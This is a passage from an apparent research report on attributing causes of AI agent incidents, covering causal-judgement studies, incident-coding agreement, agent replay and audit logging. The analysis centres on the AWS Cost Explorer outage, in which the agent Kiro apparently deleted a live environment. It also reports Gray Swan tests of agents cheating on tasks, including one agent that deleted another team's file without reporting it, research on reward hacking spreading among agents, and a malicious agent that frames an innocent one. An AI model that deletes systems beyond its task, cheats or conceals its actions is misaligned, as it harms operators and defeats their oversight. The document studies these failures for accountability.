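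For the third study, Carro and Lagnado recruited another 160 people and reversed the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. Together, the ratings from the second and third studies show how people judge the same contribution from an AI and from a person.

| Contribution | Causal rating if an AI makes it | Causal rating if a person makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hack | 56.3 | 82.0 |
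| Hacks the bank on orders | 62.2 | 84.4 |
| Asks only for money | 27.4 | 50.9 |
| Chooses to hack the bank | 79.5 | 92.7 |

The person's rating was 13 to 26 points higher in every row. The counterfactual ratings did not differ significantly in any row. People therefore seem to treat a human contribution as more causal than an identical one from an AI, even when they think both were equally necessary.

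The swap resembles the substitution test, but the story fixes what the substitute does, so the swap can't show whether a person would have acted as the AI did. It does suggest that a coder relying on intuition might choose Human too readily when a person and an AI contributed equally. That tendency would help a company that blames "user error".

One weakness of this comparison is that the groups were recruited for different studies. Participants averaged 38 years old in the second study and 45 in the third, so the swap may not be the only difference between the groups. The same weakness applies to comparisons between the second study and the two that followed.

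#### Adding a developer or dividing the AI

The fourth study added the AI's developer. In one version, the user orders the hack, and the developer had released the AI despite learning from tests that it could suggest attacks on banks. In the other, the AI chooses hacking, the developer had not tested its security adequately, and Brown leaves the AI unattended to go grocery shopping.

When the user ordered the hack, the causal ratings were 85.7 for the user, 77.9 for the developer and 54.3 for the AI. When the AI chose the hack, they were 81.8 for the developer, 73.3 for the AI and 38.1 for the user. The gap between the top two ratings was not statistically significant in either version. Adding a developer lowered the user's rating from 50.9 in the second study to 38.1 when the AI chose the hack, but did not significantly change the AI's rating.

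The causal and counterfactual ratings also conflicted most in the version with the order. Participants put the likelihood of the loss at 58.8 without the user, Brown, 28.7 without the developer and 23.8 without the AI. They rated Brown the most causal even though they thought the loss would probably have happened without him. They may have assumed that some other criminal would have misused such a capable system. If so, they accepted the premise of the substitution argument but not its conclusion, since they still held that Brown caused the loss.

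In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model, which planned the hack, and an "agentic tool", which carried it out. When the AI had chosen the means, participants gave the tool a causal rating of 78.4 and the language model 68.7. They gave the user 25.0, half his rating when the story treated the AI as one system. If anything, though, they thought his contribution was more necessary, rating the likelihood of the loss without him at 31 rather than 41.

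So which causes a story or form lists can affect how people rate each one. A taxonomy with separate entries for the model, its tools and its scaffolding might lead coders to pay less attention to the user, even if nobody had changed their view of what was necessary for the incident.

None of the five studies included an access setting, so they don't directly test how people weigh a permission against a choice. The closest comparison is the developer's failure to test adequately, which allowed the harm. Participants rated that failure about as causal as the AI that broke into the bank. A misconfigured role might get a similarly high rating, especially if participants are told who should have caught it.

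### The MIT pilot

Unlike these participants, incident coders work from written definitions and have time to apply them. In its June 2026 pilot, the MIT AI Risk Repository compared two human experts with eight language models on 10 incidents. It chose one incident from each of its seven risk domains and one more from each of the three most common. The experts followed the same instructions as the models and could use only the press reports attached to each incident.

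The two experts first coded the items separately, and the researchers used the rate at which the experts' codes matched as the human baseline. The experts then discussed their disagreements and agreed on one code for each item. The researchers scored the models against these agreed codes.

For the causal taxonomy, each incident had three codes (main cause, intent and timing), for a total of 30 codes. Every model comfortably beat the human baseline. The MIT AI Risk Repository called this taxonomy the least difficult for the models and concluded that classification by language models has "comparable accuracy to the human baseline". But the pilot measured agreement rather than accuracy, and a model could, for several reasons, beat the baseline without its codes being right.

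The most basic problem is that the experts were compared with each other, while the models were compared with the experts' consensus. Suppose the experts agree on 21 of the 30 codes. They settle the other nine by discussion, adopting expert A's answer for five and expert B's for four. Scored against the consensus, A gets 21 + 5 = 26 and B gets 21 + 4 = 25. A model that gets 24 beats the baseline of 21 but does worse than both experts.

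More generally, if the experts agree on a share *a* of the codes and always settle a disagreement by adopting one of their two answers, they match the consensus on average at a rate of

(1 + *a*) / 2

When *a* is 70 percent, a model would need more than 85 percent to do better than the average expert. Scoring the experts' original codes against the consensus would be a fairer comparison, though it would slightly favor the experts because they helped write the consensus.

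A good score pooled across the causal taxonomy's three codes may also hide mistakes about the main cause, the one field that matters in a dispute like Amazon's. Only 2 percent of the incidents in the MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker are coded as pre-deployment, and almost all the rest are post-deployment, so a model that always picks "post-deployment" will nearly always get the timing right. The imaginary model with 24 correct codes could have all 10 timings and all 10 intents right but only 4 of the 10 main causes.

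The consensus may also be wrong, because the experts had only press reports, and discussion can't supply facts that the reports leave out. If two experts read the coverage of the Cost Explorer outage and agreed that AI was the main cause, a model could give the same answer without anyone knowing whether Kiro chose to delete the environment.

Other parts of the pilot show how hard the task is for people. The experts' agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the risk level under the EU AI Act, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This statistic is for categories with a natural order. It penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 4 is penalised nine times as heavily as one between 2 and 3.

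Four of the eight models scored below 0 on the EU risk levels, which is worse than chance. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and propose clearer instructions. With these instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline, but it was tested on the same 10 incidents that had guided the revisions. The researchers plan to set aside some human-coded incidents for later checks.

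The pilot also measured how often a model gave the same answer when it coded an incident three times. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 did so 94 percent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 69 percent of the time. Repeatable answers make totals more stable, but they can still be wrong, because a model can make the same mistake every time. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* advises treating patterns in this kind of data as illustrative until further validation.

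#### When a model agrees with people more than they agree with each other

A fairer design compares a model with individual people rather than with their consensus. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) did this for a simpler task, deciding whether an incident belonged to a given topic. For injuries involving autonomous vehicles, agreement averaged 0.69 between the model and a person and 0.56 between two people. For chatbots, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68. The paper calls the comparison a sanity check because it had only three to six pairs of people per topic.

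Even a large, reliable difference of this kind would not show that the model was right. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question, each person independently gives the most common answer 80 percent of the time. Two people will agree with a probability of

(0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 68%

A model that always gives the most common answer will agree with each person 80 percent of the time. It will seem more reliable than the people, whether or not that answer is true.

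### Overlap, kappa and raw agreement

Other groups have reported higher agreement between people, but they used different measures and coded different things.

In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026) developed a taxonomy for attacks on AI systems, and three of them used it to label five incidents. Because coders could enter their own labels, the team measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels coders share divided by the number of distinct labels they use in total. If one coder lists broad access, missing review and the agent's choice, and another lists broad access, missing review and a vague request, they share two of four labels and score 0.5.

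Agreement scores between the human coders ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. The average was 0.71, about what two coders would score if they shared five of seven labels. Bieringer and colleagues found the most disagreement about types of harm, where two of the coders had much less background than the third. ChatGPT agreed less with the human coders, scoring around 0.55. These scores cover the whole taxonomy, not just causes, and the taxonomy doesn't yet cover AI agents.

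In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), engineers had a narrower task. They sorted 156 serious failures in a Microsoft service that runs AI models into four root causes: infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the models, and operations. They had internal logs, postmortems and a rulebook that the team had revised after a trial round. To check consistency, engineers coded 31 incidents again without relying on the original labels. About 90 percent of the new codes matched the originals, and Cohen's kappa was 0.89.

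Cohen's kappa corrects for the matches that coders would get by chance. If *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

The four causes accounted for about 20, 16, 60 and 4 percent of the 156 incidents. Two coders who assigned causes at random in those proportions would agree with a probability of

0.20² + 0.16² + 0.60² + 0.04² ≈ 0.43

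If the 31 incidents had the same mix, two disagreements would give an observed agreement of 29/31, or 0.935, and

κ = (0.935 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43) ≈ 0.89

A third disagreement would have lowered kappa to about 0.83. Because the sample was small, Ranganathan and colleagues give a wide 95 percent confidence interval, from 0.75 to 1.00.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports even higher agreement on root causes, at 0.930. But its coders labelled the incidents in several rounds and kept the best result, so the figure doesn't measure how well two people would agree if they hadn't helped write the labelling rules.

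| Source | What people coded | Measure | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Severity of harm | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.31 |
| *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* | Whether an incident fits a topic | Cohen's kappa | 0.56 and 0.68 |
| Bieringer and colleagues | All fields of a security taxonomy | Jaccard index | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | One of four root causes | Cohen's kappa | 0.89 |

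The last column is not a sound basis for ranking these sources, because agreement scores depend on the measure used and on how common each label is. If two coders use seven different labels between them and share five, they score 0.71 on the Jaccard index, but zero if only identical lists count as agreement. Kappa can also differ when raw agreement is the same. Suppose two coders agree on 90 of 100 incidents, and each codes half of them as AI and half as Human. Chance agreement is 50 percent, so kappa is 0.80. If each coder instead codes 90 as AI and 10 as Human, and they still agree on 90 incidents, chance agreement is 82 percent and kappa is only 0.44.

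The tasks also differ. Microsoft's engineers knew their own service and had records that no outsider could see, while someone coding incidents for a public database may have only a few news stories and a company's denial. The engineers' kappa of 0.89 is therefore no reason to expect the same level of agreement among people coding the AWS outage.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between annotators using CSET's taxonomy but did not remove it, partly because they bring their own cultural and personal experience. The paper gives no agreement figure.

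### From agreement to validity

Agreement between coders measures the reliability of their codes, while validity is whether the codes are correct. If each incident has a single correct code, two coders who disagree can't both be right, so if they disagree on 30 percent of incidents, their average error rate must be at least 15 percent. But even if they agree on every incident, they could both be wrong every time.

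Disagreement on a field like MIT's main cause doesn't always mean a coder made an error, since AI and Human can both be defensible codes for the same outage. In that case, the form would be at fault for the low agreement, and training the coders to agree would only hide the problem.

A rule for breaking ties can make coders agree without helping them identify the cause. When a Microsoft incident had several causes, Ranganathan and colleagues coded the one that appeared earliest in the incident summary. One summary of the AWS outage might begin "A misconfigured role allowed an agent to delete a live environment", and another might begin "An agent deleted a live environment, using a misconfigured role". Coders who follow the rule would all choose the configuration for the first summary and the agent for the second, because their answer depends on which cause the summary's writer mentioned first.

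*Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which classifies failures in how AI systems are measured, shows how a shared convention can have a similar effect. Its author and an engineer at Meta separately labelled 20 incidents and agreed on all of them, including four that the engineer found ambiguous. The paper calls this strong evidence that its categories are unambiguous. But both labelled incidents by their consequences, and in one borderline case both chose the category that matched "the named cause". Their agreement shows that the categories are easy to apply to those descriptions, but not that the descriptions named the right cause.

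People can also agree because they share intuitions. Participants in the bank-hacking studies tended to rate a person as more causal than an AI that did the same thing, without a matching difference in their counterfactual ratings. If coders share this tendency, recruiting more of them will make the average more precise but won't remove it. Models trained on human writing and tested against human codes may well have the same tendency.

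High agreement is still useful because it shows that other people can apply the definitions, and it makes a change of coder a less likely explanation for a rise in incidents coded as AI. Low agreement is a good reason to rewrite a definition or to stop relying on small differences between totals.

The bank-hacking results are encouraging for records that test each factor separately, since participants who rated the user well above the AI as a cause still recognised that both were needed. But counterfactual judgements vary too. When the user ordered the hack, participants put the likelihood of the loss without him at 24 in the original story and 59 in the version with a developer, although he gave the same order in both. A coder would need to know whether "without him" means that nobody gives the order or that somebody else does.

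The facts needed to answer may also be missing. Paeth and colleagues say that the counterfactual behind an AI incident is sometimes unattainable, and that even a system's developer may lack the necessary records because logs can be incomplete, corrupted or deliberately destroyed. To measure validity, researchers would have to give coders press reports of incidents whose counterfactuals were already known by other means, then count how often the coders got them right.

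## Rerunning the agent to test the counterfactual

People who have been through an accident remember it, so nobody can put them back where they were and see what they do the second time. An AI agent can start again from a saved state, knowing nothing about what came next. Replay means rerunning an agent from a recorded state, with one thing changed, to see whether the outcome changes. It has five steps:

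1. Restore the state just before the step in question, including the agent's files, permissions, instructions and message history.
2. Change one factor and leave everything else alone.
3. Let the agent continue by itself many times, and record how often the harm occurs.
4. Run the same number of continuations with nothing changed.
5. Compare the two rates.

The unchanged reruns are necessary because agents choose their output partly at random and may avoid the harm the second time by luck. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several corrections of one step, reruns everything after it, and attributes the failure to that step if any correction leads to success. If the agent would recover by luck in one of every five reruns, an investigator who tries five corrections that have no effect will see at least one seem to work 67 percent of the time.

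*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) avoids this by comparing each correction with a placebo. It restores the state before a chosen step, replaces the agent's action, and lets the agent continue five times. It then puts the original action back, runs five more continuations, and subtracts the second success rate from the first.

For the Cost Explorer outage, replay could test each of the three conditions separately, as well as the substitution view.

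| Change to the restored state | Question |
|---|---|
| Narrow the role so that it can't delete the environment | Was the broad access (*B*) a but-for cause? |
| Replace the deletion with a smaller repair | Was the agent's choice (*D*) a but-for cause? |
| Require a colleague's approval | Was the missing review (*N*) a but-for cause? |
| Put another model inside the same agent | Would other models have caused the outage? |
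| Give the job to an engineer | Would a person have caused the outage? |

Replay also helps investigators use outage rates to judge what caused a single outage. Tian and Pearl's bounds on the probability of necessity (PN) can be very wide with only general outage rates. In a replay, let *a* be the share of unchanged reruns that end in an outage, and *p* the share of changed reruns that do. The investigator decides which reruns get the change, so confounding is not a problem. If every unchanged rerun ends in an outage, *a* is 1 and both bounds equal 1 − *p*, so the investigator can calculate PN without assuming monotonicity. If *a* is 0.6 and *p* is 0.1, PN is between 83 and 100 percent.

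### Exact and statistical replay

An exact replay reproduces the original run step by step. It requires the same model weights, random seed and arithmetic, so it is mainly an option for organisations that run a model on their own hardware. Even then, Du and Chen had to run their replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server, because handling several requests together can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them.

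Customers of a hosted model can't control any of this. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) notes that hosted models vary even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, and that some current models may not accept the setting. The alternative is statistical replay, in which the investigator compares outcome rates over many reruns and gives confidence intervals. Shah's software also reports how often the replayed agent takes the same actions as the original. An outsider rerunning Kiro on a hosted model would be limited to this kind of replay.

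Restoring a saved state repeatedly can give consistent results that still differ from the original run. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested 24 saved states of an environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when the failure rate was 20 percent. The saved states did not include the position of the random number generator, and restoring it removed every divergence.

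Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment shows that comparing restored copies with each other is a poor check of replay accuracy. It doesn't show that replay errors would alter a verdict about an agent, because it used a fixed script instead of a language model and the final result never changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to report how well an unedited replay matches the live run before drawing any conclusion from an edited one.

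Some runs can't be restored. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) re-executed the recorded commands of 94 coding runs and dropped any run whose output or files no longer matched. They could reconstruct 70 runs, or 74 percent. These were isolated programming tasks without network access, and a live cloud service would presumably be harder to restore.

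Shah points out that rerunning the agent can also make a harmless step look like a cause. Suppose Kiro read a harmless log file at step 3 and chose deletion at step 9. Rerunning from step 3 also gives the agent a new choice at step 9, so some reruns will avoid the deletion, and reading the log will look like a cause. Shah's solution is to find the latest step at which letting the agent decide again still makes a clear difference to the outcome. Here that would be step 9, because no decision after the deletion can prevent the outage.

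### From Who&When to replayed labels

Most research on finding the cause of an agent's failure has used logs rather than rerunning agents. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced the usual starting point, the Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. A model reads each log and has to name the responsible agent and the step with the decisive error.

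Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts. Their definition therefore combines a but-for test with a rule for choosing among causes. The best accuracy was 53.5 percent for identifying the agent that made the decisive error and 14.2 percent for identifying the step where it occurred.

The correct answers in Who&When are judgements by three experts, who spent 84 hours on the logs but did not rerun the agents. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own annotations and settled these by discussion. Under the definition, the actions after the corrected step are also adjusted to be correct, but in a replay the agent continues by itself and may make a new mistake.

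Scores have risen a lot since then. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model maps how each step used information from earlier ones, then picks the decisive error. At best, this method identifies the agent in 72.3 percent of Who&When cases and the step in 52.7 percent. Newer models explain part of the rise, since one of the original 2025 methods now finds up to 37.5 percent of the steps with them.

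DeFA finds the step in up to 80.3 percent of 300 text-based failures from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. In the failures with several agents, it finds the agent up to 85.4 percent of the time. The labels in Who&When Pro have better causal support. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's creators inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures. The inserted error is therefore a but-for cause by design. But this method leaves out overdetermined failures, in which removing one error would not have prevented the failure.

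High scores don't always reflect causal reasoning either. Canale and Soulis cite Naagarajan and Streif's finding that always naming the last step is correct 67 to 96 percent of the time on existing benchmarks. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also found that predictors that never check one step against another can match or beat GPT-4.1.

#### What happens at the labelled step

Shen and colleagues used replay to test the labels directly. They restarted the agent repeatedly from many points in a failed run and measured its chance of still succeeding from each point. If a labelled mistake caused the failure, that chance should drop at the labelled step.

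Researchers tested whether the steps that AI judges blamed for a coding agent's failures had lowered its chance of success. They ran 15,576 continuations of 47 failed runs, about 331 per run, for which four AI judges had given 162 labels. At 107 of the labelled steps, or 66 percent, the chance of success did not drop at all. Only 7 labels matched the point of the largest drop. The two newest judges also found mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator flagged only one of those 10, but 5 of the human's 10 tested labels showed no drop.

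Studies of incident coders lack this check on whether anything changed at the step a coder named. The judges' labels were also poor guides to where to restart the agent. In calculations from the measured curves, restarting at the best point raised expected success from 44 to 57 percent, while restarting at the step a judge labeled lowered it by 3 to 8 points.

The same method divides a failure among its steps. Suppose an agent begins with an 80 percent chance of finishing safely. The chance falls to 70 percent after the agent reads outdated instructions, to 10 percent when it decides that a live environment is a test copy, and to zero when it deletes the environment. The drops are 10, 60 and 10 points, so the three steps account for 12.5, 75 and 12.5 percent of the loss.

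These shares add up to 100 percent because the steps happened in a fixed order, unlike the access setting and the choice of actor. But the shares would not help divide responsibility between Kiro and its role. The broad access was there from the start, so it would never produce a drop and would get no share, even if narrowing it would have prevented the outage.

#### Scoring a diagnosis by its effect

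Canale and Soulis used no labels. They gave 13 models the logs of 62 failures in a simulated online shop and asked each model for one replacement action. The best, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points over the placebo, although none of the differences between models were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

If replacing an action makes the run succeed, that is good evidence that the original action was a but-for cause of the failure in that run. Other actions may also be but-for causes, because different replacements at different steps may each make the run succeed. A failed replacement is weaker evidence that the original action was not a but-for cause, since a better replacement may exist. No model could repair five of the 62 failures, and it is unclear whether replacing any single action would have fixed them.

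### Signed records and replay in Audita

All these methods depend on an accurate log, but the company that keeps it may have to pay for the damage, which gives it a reason to alter the log. Audita, Du and Chen's auditing system, combines replay with records that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each message between agents includes its author's digital signature, a list of the earlier messages it acts on, and its intended effect. The system also seals batches of messages cryptographically, so that later forgeries or deletions leave a trace.

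An investigator defines the harm, and Audita works backwards through the messages that led to it:

1. It checks that each command took effect and that the effect contributed to the harm, which would exclude the clean-up script in the earlier example.
2. It applies Halpern's definition to the remaining commands and to any required actions that nobody took, and gives each cause a degree of responsibility.
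3. It replays the incident with each proposed cause changed, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a preset margin.

All of Du and Chen's tests use models in which the first two steps agree with the NESS test. Audita can also change several commands at once, so it finds the causes in the two-agent case, which methods that change one step at a time miss.

#### Test results

Du and Chen simulated a set of incidents modelled on 42 public reports of robot accidents. Audita assigned the right degree of responsibility in every incident. Two of the cases had identical written records, but in one case a second command had been physically blocked. A method that reads only the written record must give both cases the same answer, so it gets one wrong. In 300 accidents that nobody had caused, Audita assigned no blame, while AI judges named a culprit every time, though their instructions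 allowed the answer "none".

The team also tested groups of language models solving maths problems, and measured how far each method's degrees of responsibility were from the correct ones. An AI judge had an error of 0.589. Audita had an error of 0.170, or 0.159 in a version that didn't see the right answers. In 95 to 98 percent of the failures that began with a single fault, the agent that made the mistake and the agent that should have caught it were both causes, so a field for one main cause would have left one of them out.

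These results are weaker evidence about causation than they seem. Du and Chen's correct answers include their own rules about each agent's duties. Without those rules, Audita's error was 0.408, the same as for methods that change one step at a time. On the maths problems, then, its advantage over those methods came from knowing the duties. On the logs in Who&When, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent 40.8 percent of the time, slightly less often than the AI judges did.

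#### Three assumptions

Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions:

- Investigators can rerun every component exactly. With hosted models, Audita can offer only statistical support.
- Agents influence one another only through recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31 percent of the coordination off the record, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible, although Audita never assigned anyone too much.
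- Nobody steals a signing key. Someone who holds a valid key may still behave as badly as they like.

Most companies would find the second assumption hard to meet, because an engineer can tell a colleague in person to ignore a warning, which leaves no signed record of the instruction.

### When an innocent agent is a but-for cause

Du and Chen also show how a malicious agent can deliberately make an innocent agent a cause of harm. The malicious agent behaves normally unless it receives a certain harmless message from the innocent agent, in which case it sends a destructive command that cites the message. The harm would not occur without that message, so the message is a but-for cause, and replay confirms it. In 600 simulated incidents using this trick and a related one, the innocent agent's degree of responsibility rose to 1 every time.

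The causal test is working properly here, because an agent can be a factual cause of harm without being at fault. Audita therefore reports separately what duties an agent had, whether it breached them, whether its conduct made a difference, and how serious the harm was. It finds an agent culpable only if the agent both breached a duty and was a cause. It cleared the innocent agent in all 600 incidents and identified the attacker.

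This protection depends on the quality of the list of duties. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed the standard of conduct, 69.8 percent of the findings on culpability flipped. The separation is still useful for the AWS dispute. If Kiro would not have touched the environment without the engineer's request, the request was a but-for cause of the outage. Replay could establish that, but not whether the request was a "user error", because that depends on what AWS expected its engineers to do.

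### A two-by-two test for the Cost Explorer outage

Amazon could use four groups of runs to test the actor and the access setting together. Kiro would do the job with the December role in one group and with a role that can't delete the environment in another. Engineers working by hand would do it with the same two roles in the other two groups. Every run would have its own copy of the environment, with the same fault, the same request and no review.

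| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Under broad access, Kiro and the engineers cause outages equally often | Amazon's claim that the AI made no difference to the risk |
| Kiro causes more outages than the engineers, but only under broad access | The joint-causation view |
| Kiro causes more outages under both roles | A problem with the agent that narrower access doesn't fix |
| Narrowing the role changes nothing for either actor | Some other route to the outage |

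The number of runs depends on how rare outages are. Take the invented rates used earlier for broad access, 50 outages per 10,000 tasks for the AI and 5 for a person. Researchers commonly accept a 5 percent chance of finding a difference where none exists (the significance level) and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one (the power). These choices put the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 into the standard formula for the runs needed in each group:

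*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

With *p₁* = 0.005 and *p₂* = 0.0005, this gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.004975 + 0.0005) / 0.0045² ≈ 2,100

Amazon would expect about 11 outages in the AI group and one in the other. The formula is only approximate for such small counts, and a common correction raises the required group size to about 2,550. Checking that the AI's effect is larger under broad access than under narrow access requires about 2,200 per group, only slightly more than the uncorrected figure, because the groups with narrow access have so few outages that they add little random variation.

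Thousands of runs are practical when software does all the work. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Some of the experiments changed only a label that marked a teammate's cheating as accepted or rejected. Human work is the obstacle to testing at this scale, since two groups of 2,100 manual repairs, at an hour each, would take one engineer about two years.

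#### Starting from the recorded state

Starting every run from the recorded state could make the test much smaller. The rate of 50 per 10,000 covers all tasks, and most tasks never bring an agent near a dangerous decision. The recorded state is one where deletion was evidently a live option. Suppose that from there Kiro deletes the environment in 40 percent of runs and engineers do so in 10 percent. The same formula then requires only 29 runs per group:

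7.84 × (0.24 + 0.09) / 0.3² ≈ 29

Finding 29 engineers who haven't heard of the outage is realistic, but a group that small is enough only if the engineers' rate differs greatly from the agent's. If the engineers' rate were 35 percent, each group would need nearly 1,500 runs.

The smaller test also shows only what people would probably have done on this job, not how often they cause outages in general. The result also depends on where the runs start. Engineers who take over just before the deletion start with Kiro's diagnosis, which may lead them into the same mistake. To test Amazon's substitution claim, the runs should begin when the request arrives.

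### Changing only the model

Tests that give different models the same tasks already show how much the choice of model can matter. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on the same scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Differences this large are hard to explain by the configuration alone.

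Gray Swan measured cheating, however, not outages. In one example that does resemble an operational accident, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. But a model that rarely cheats could still honestly mistake a live environment for a test copy, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often each model would have taken down Cost Explorer.

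Testing a model swap inside a real incident also requires an actual rerun, in which the new model continues from the state the old one left behind. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) cites work by Gonuguntla showing that joining the first half of one model's log to the second half of another's gives the wrong scores for model switches.

### Missing logs, retired models and altered systems

Nobody outside Amazon could carry out these tests on the December outage. An investigator would need at least:

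- the engineer's request and the agent's full message history;
- the agent's standing instructions, tools and approval settings;
- the exact model version and its sampling settings;
- the role as it was in December;
- a copy of the environment, including the original fault.

A company's ordinary logs may not contain enough information to rerun the agent. Du and Chen note that standard agent logs omit random seeds, model identifiers, the messages each command acted on, and the command's intended effect. More complete records help even when nobody reruns the agent. According to Canale and Soulis, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) shows that full traces and reproducible environments improve attribution.

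Outsiders also can't rerun the agent once the developer withdraws that version of the model. Replaying the incident with the model's successor shows only what the successor would do. If the developer still has the old weights, it is the only party able to run the test, and it has the most to lose from the result.

The system around the agent changes too, often within hours, because operators want to prevent a second accident. If someone reran Kiro at AWS now, under mandatory peer review, a reviewer might stop the deletion, and the outage would seem impossible. The investigator has to restore the old configuration as well as the agent's old state.

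Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate a serious incident without delay. But before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system during the investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Paragraph 42 of the European Commission's draft guidance interprets this broadly, requiring notice of any change that could harm the assessment.

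Paragraph 43 lists what to consider when deciding whether a change counts:

- changes to components directly involved in the incident, including software updates, hardware replacements and "configuration changes";
- changes that affect the data available to investigators, such as overwriting training data or disabling monitoring tools;
- changes that make it harder to reconstruct the sequence of events, such as editing log files.

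Under this draft, a provider might have to notify the authorities before narrowing a misconfigured role, even though that is the obvious emergency repair. After giving notice, the provider could make the change without keeping a copy of the old system. The rule also binds providers, but the role may belong to a customer who uses the system. For replay, it would be more useful to require whoever controls the configuration to save the logs, the role and a copy of the environment before changing any of them.
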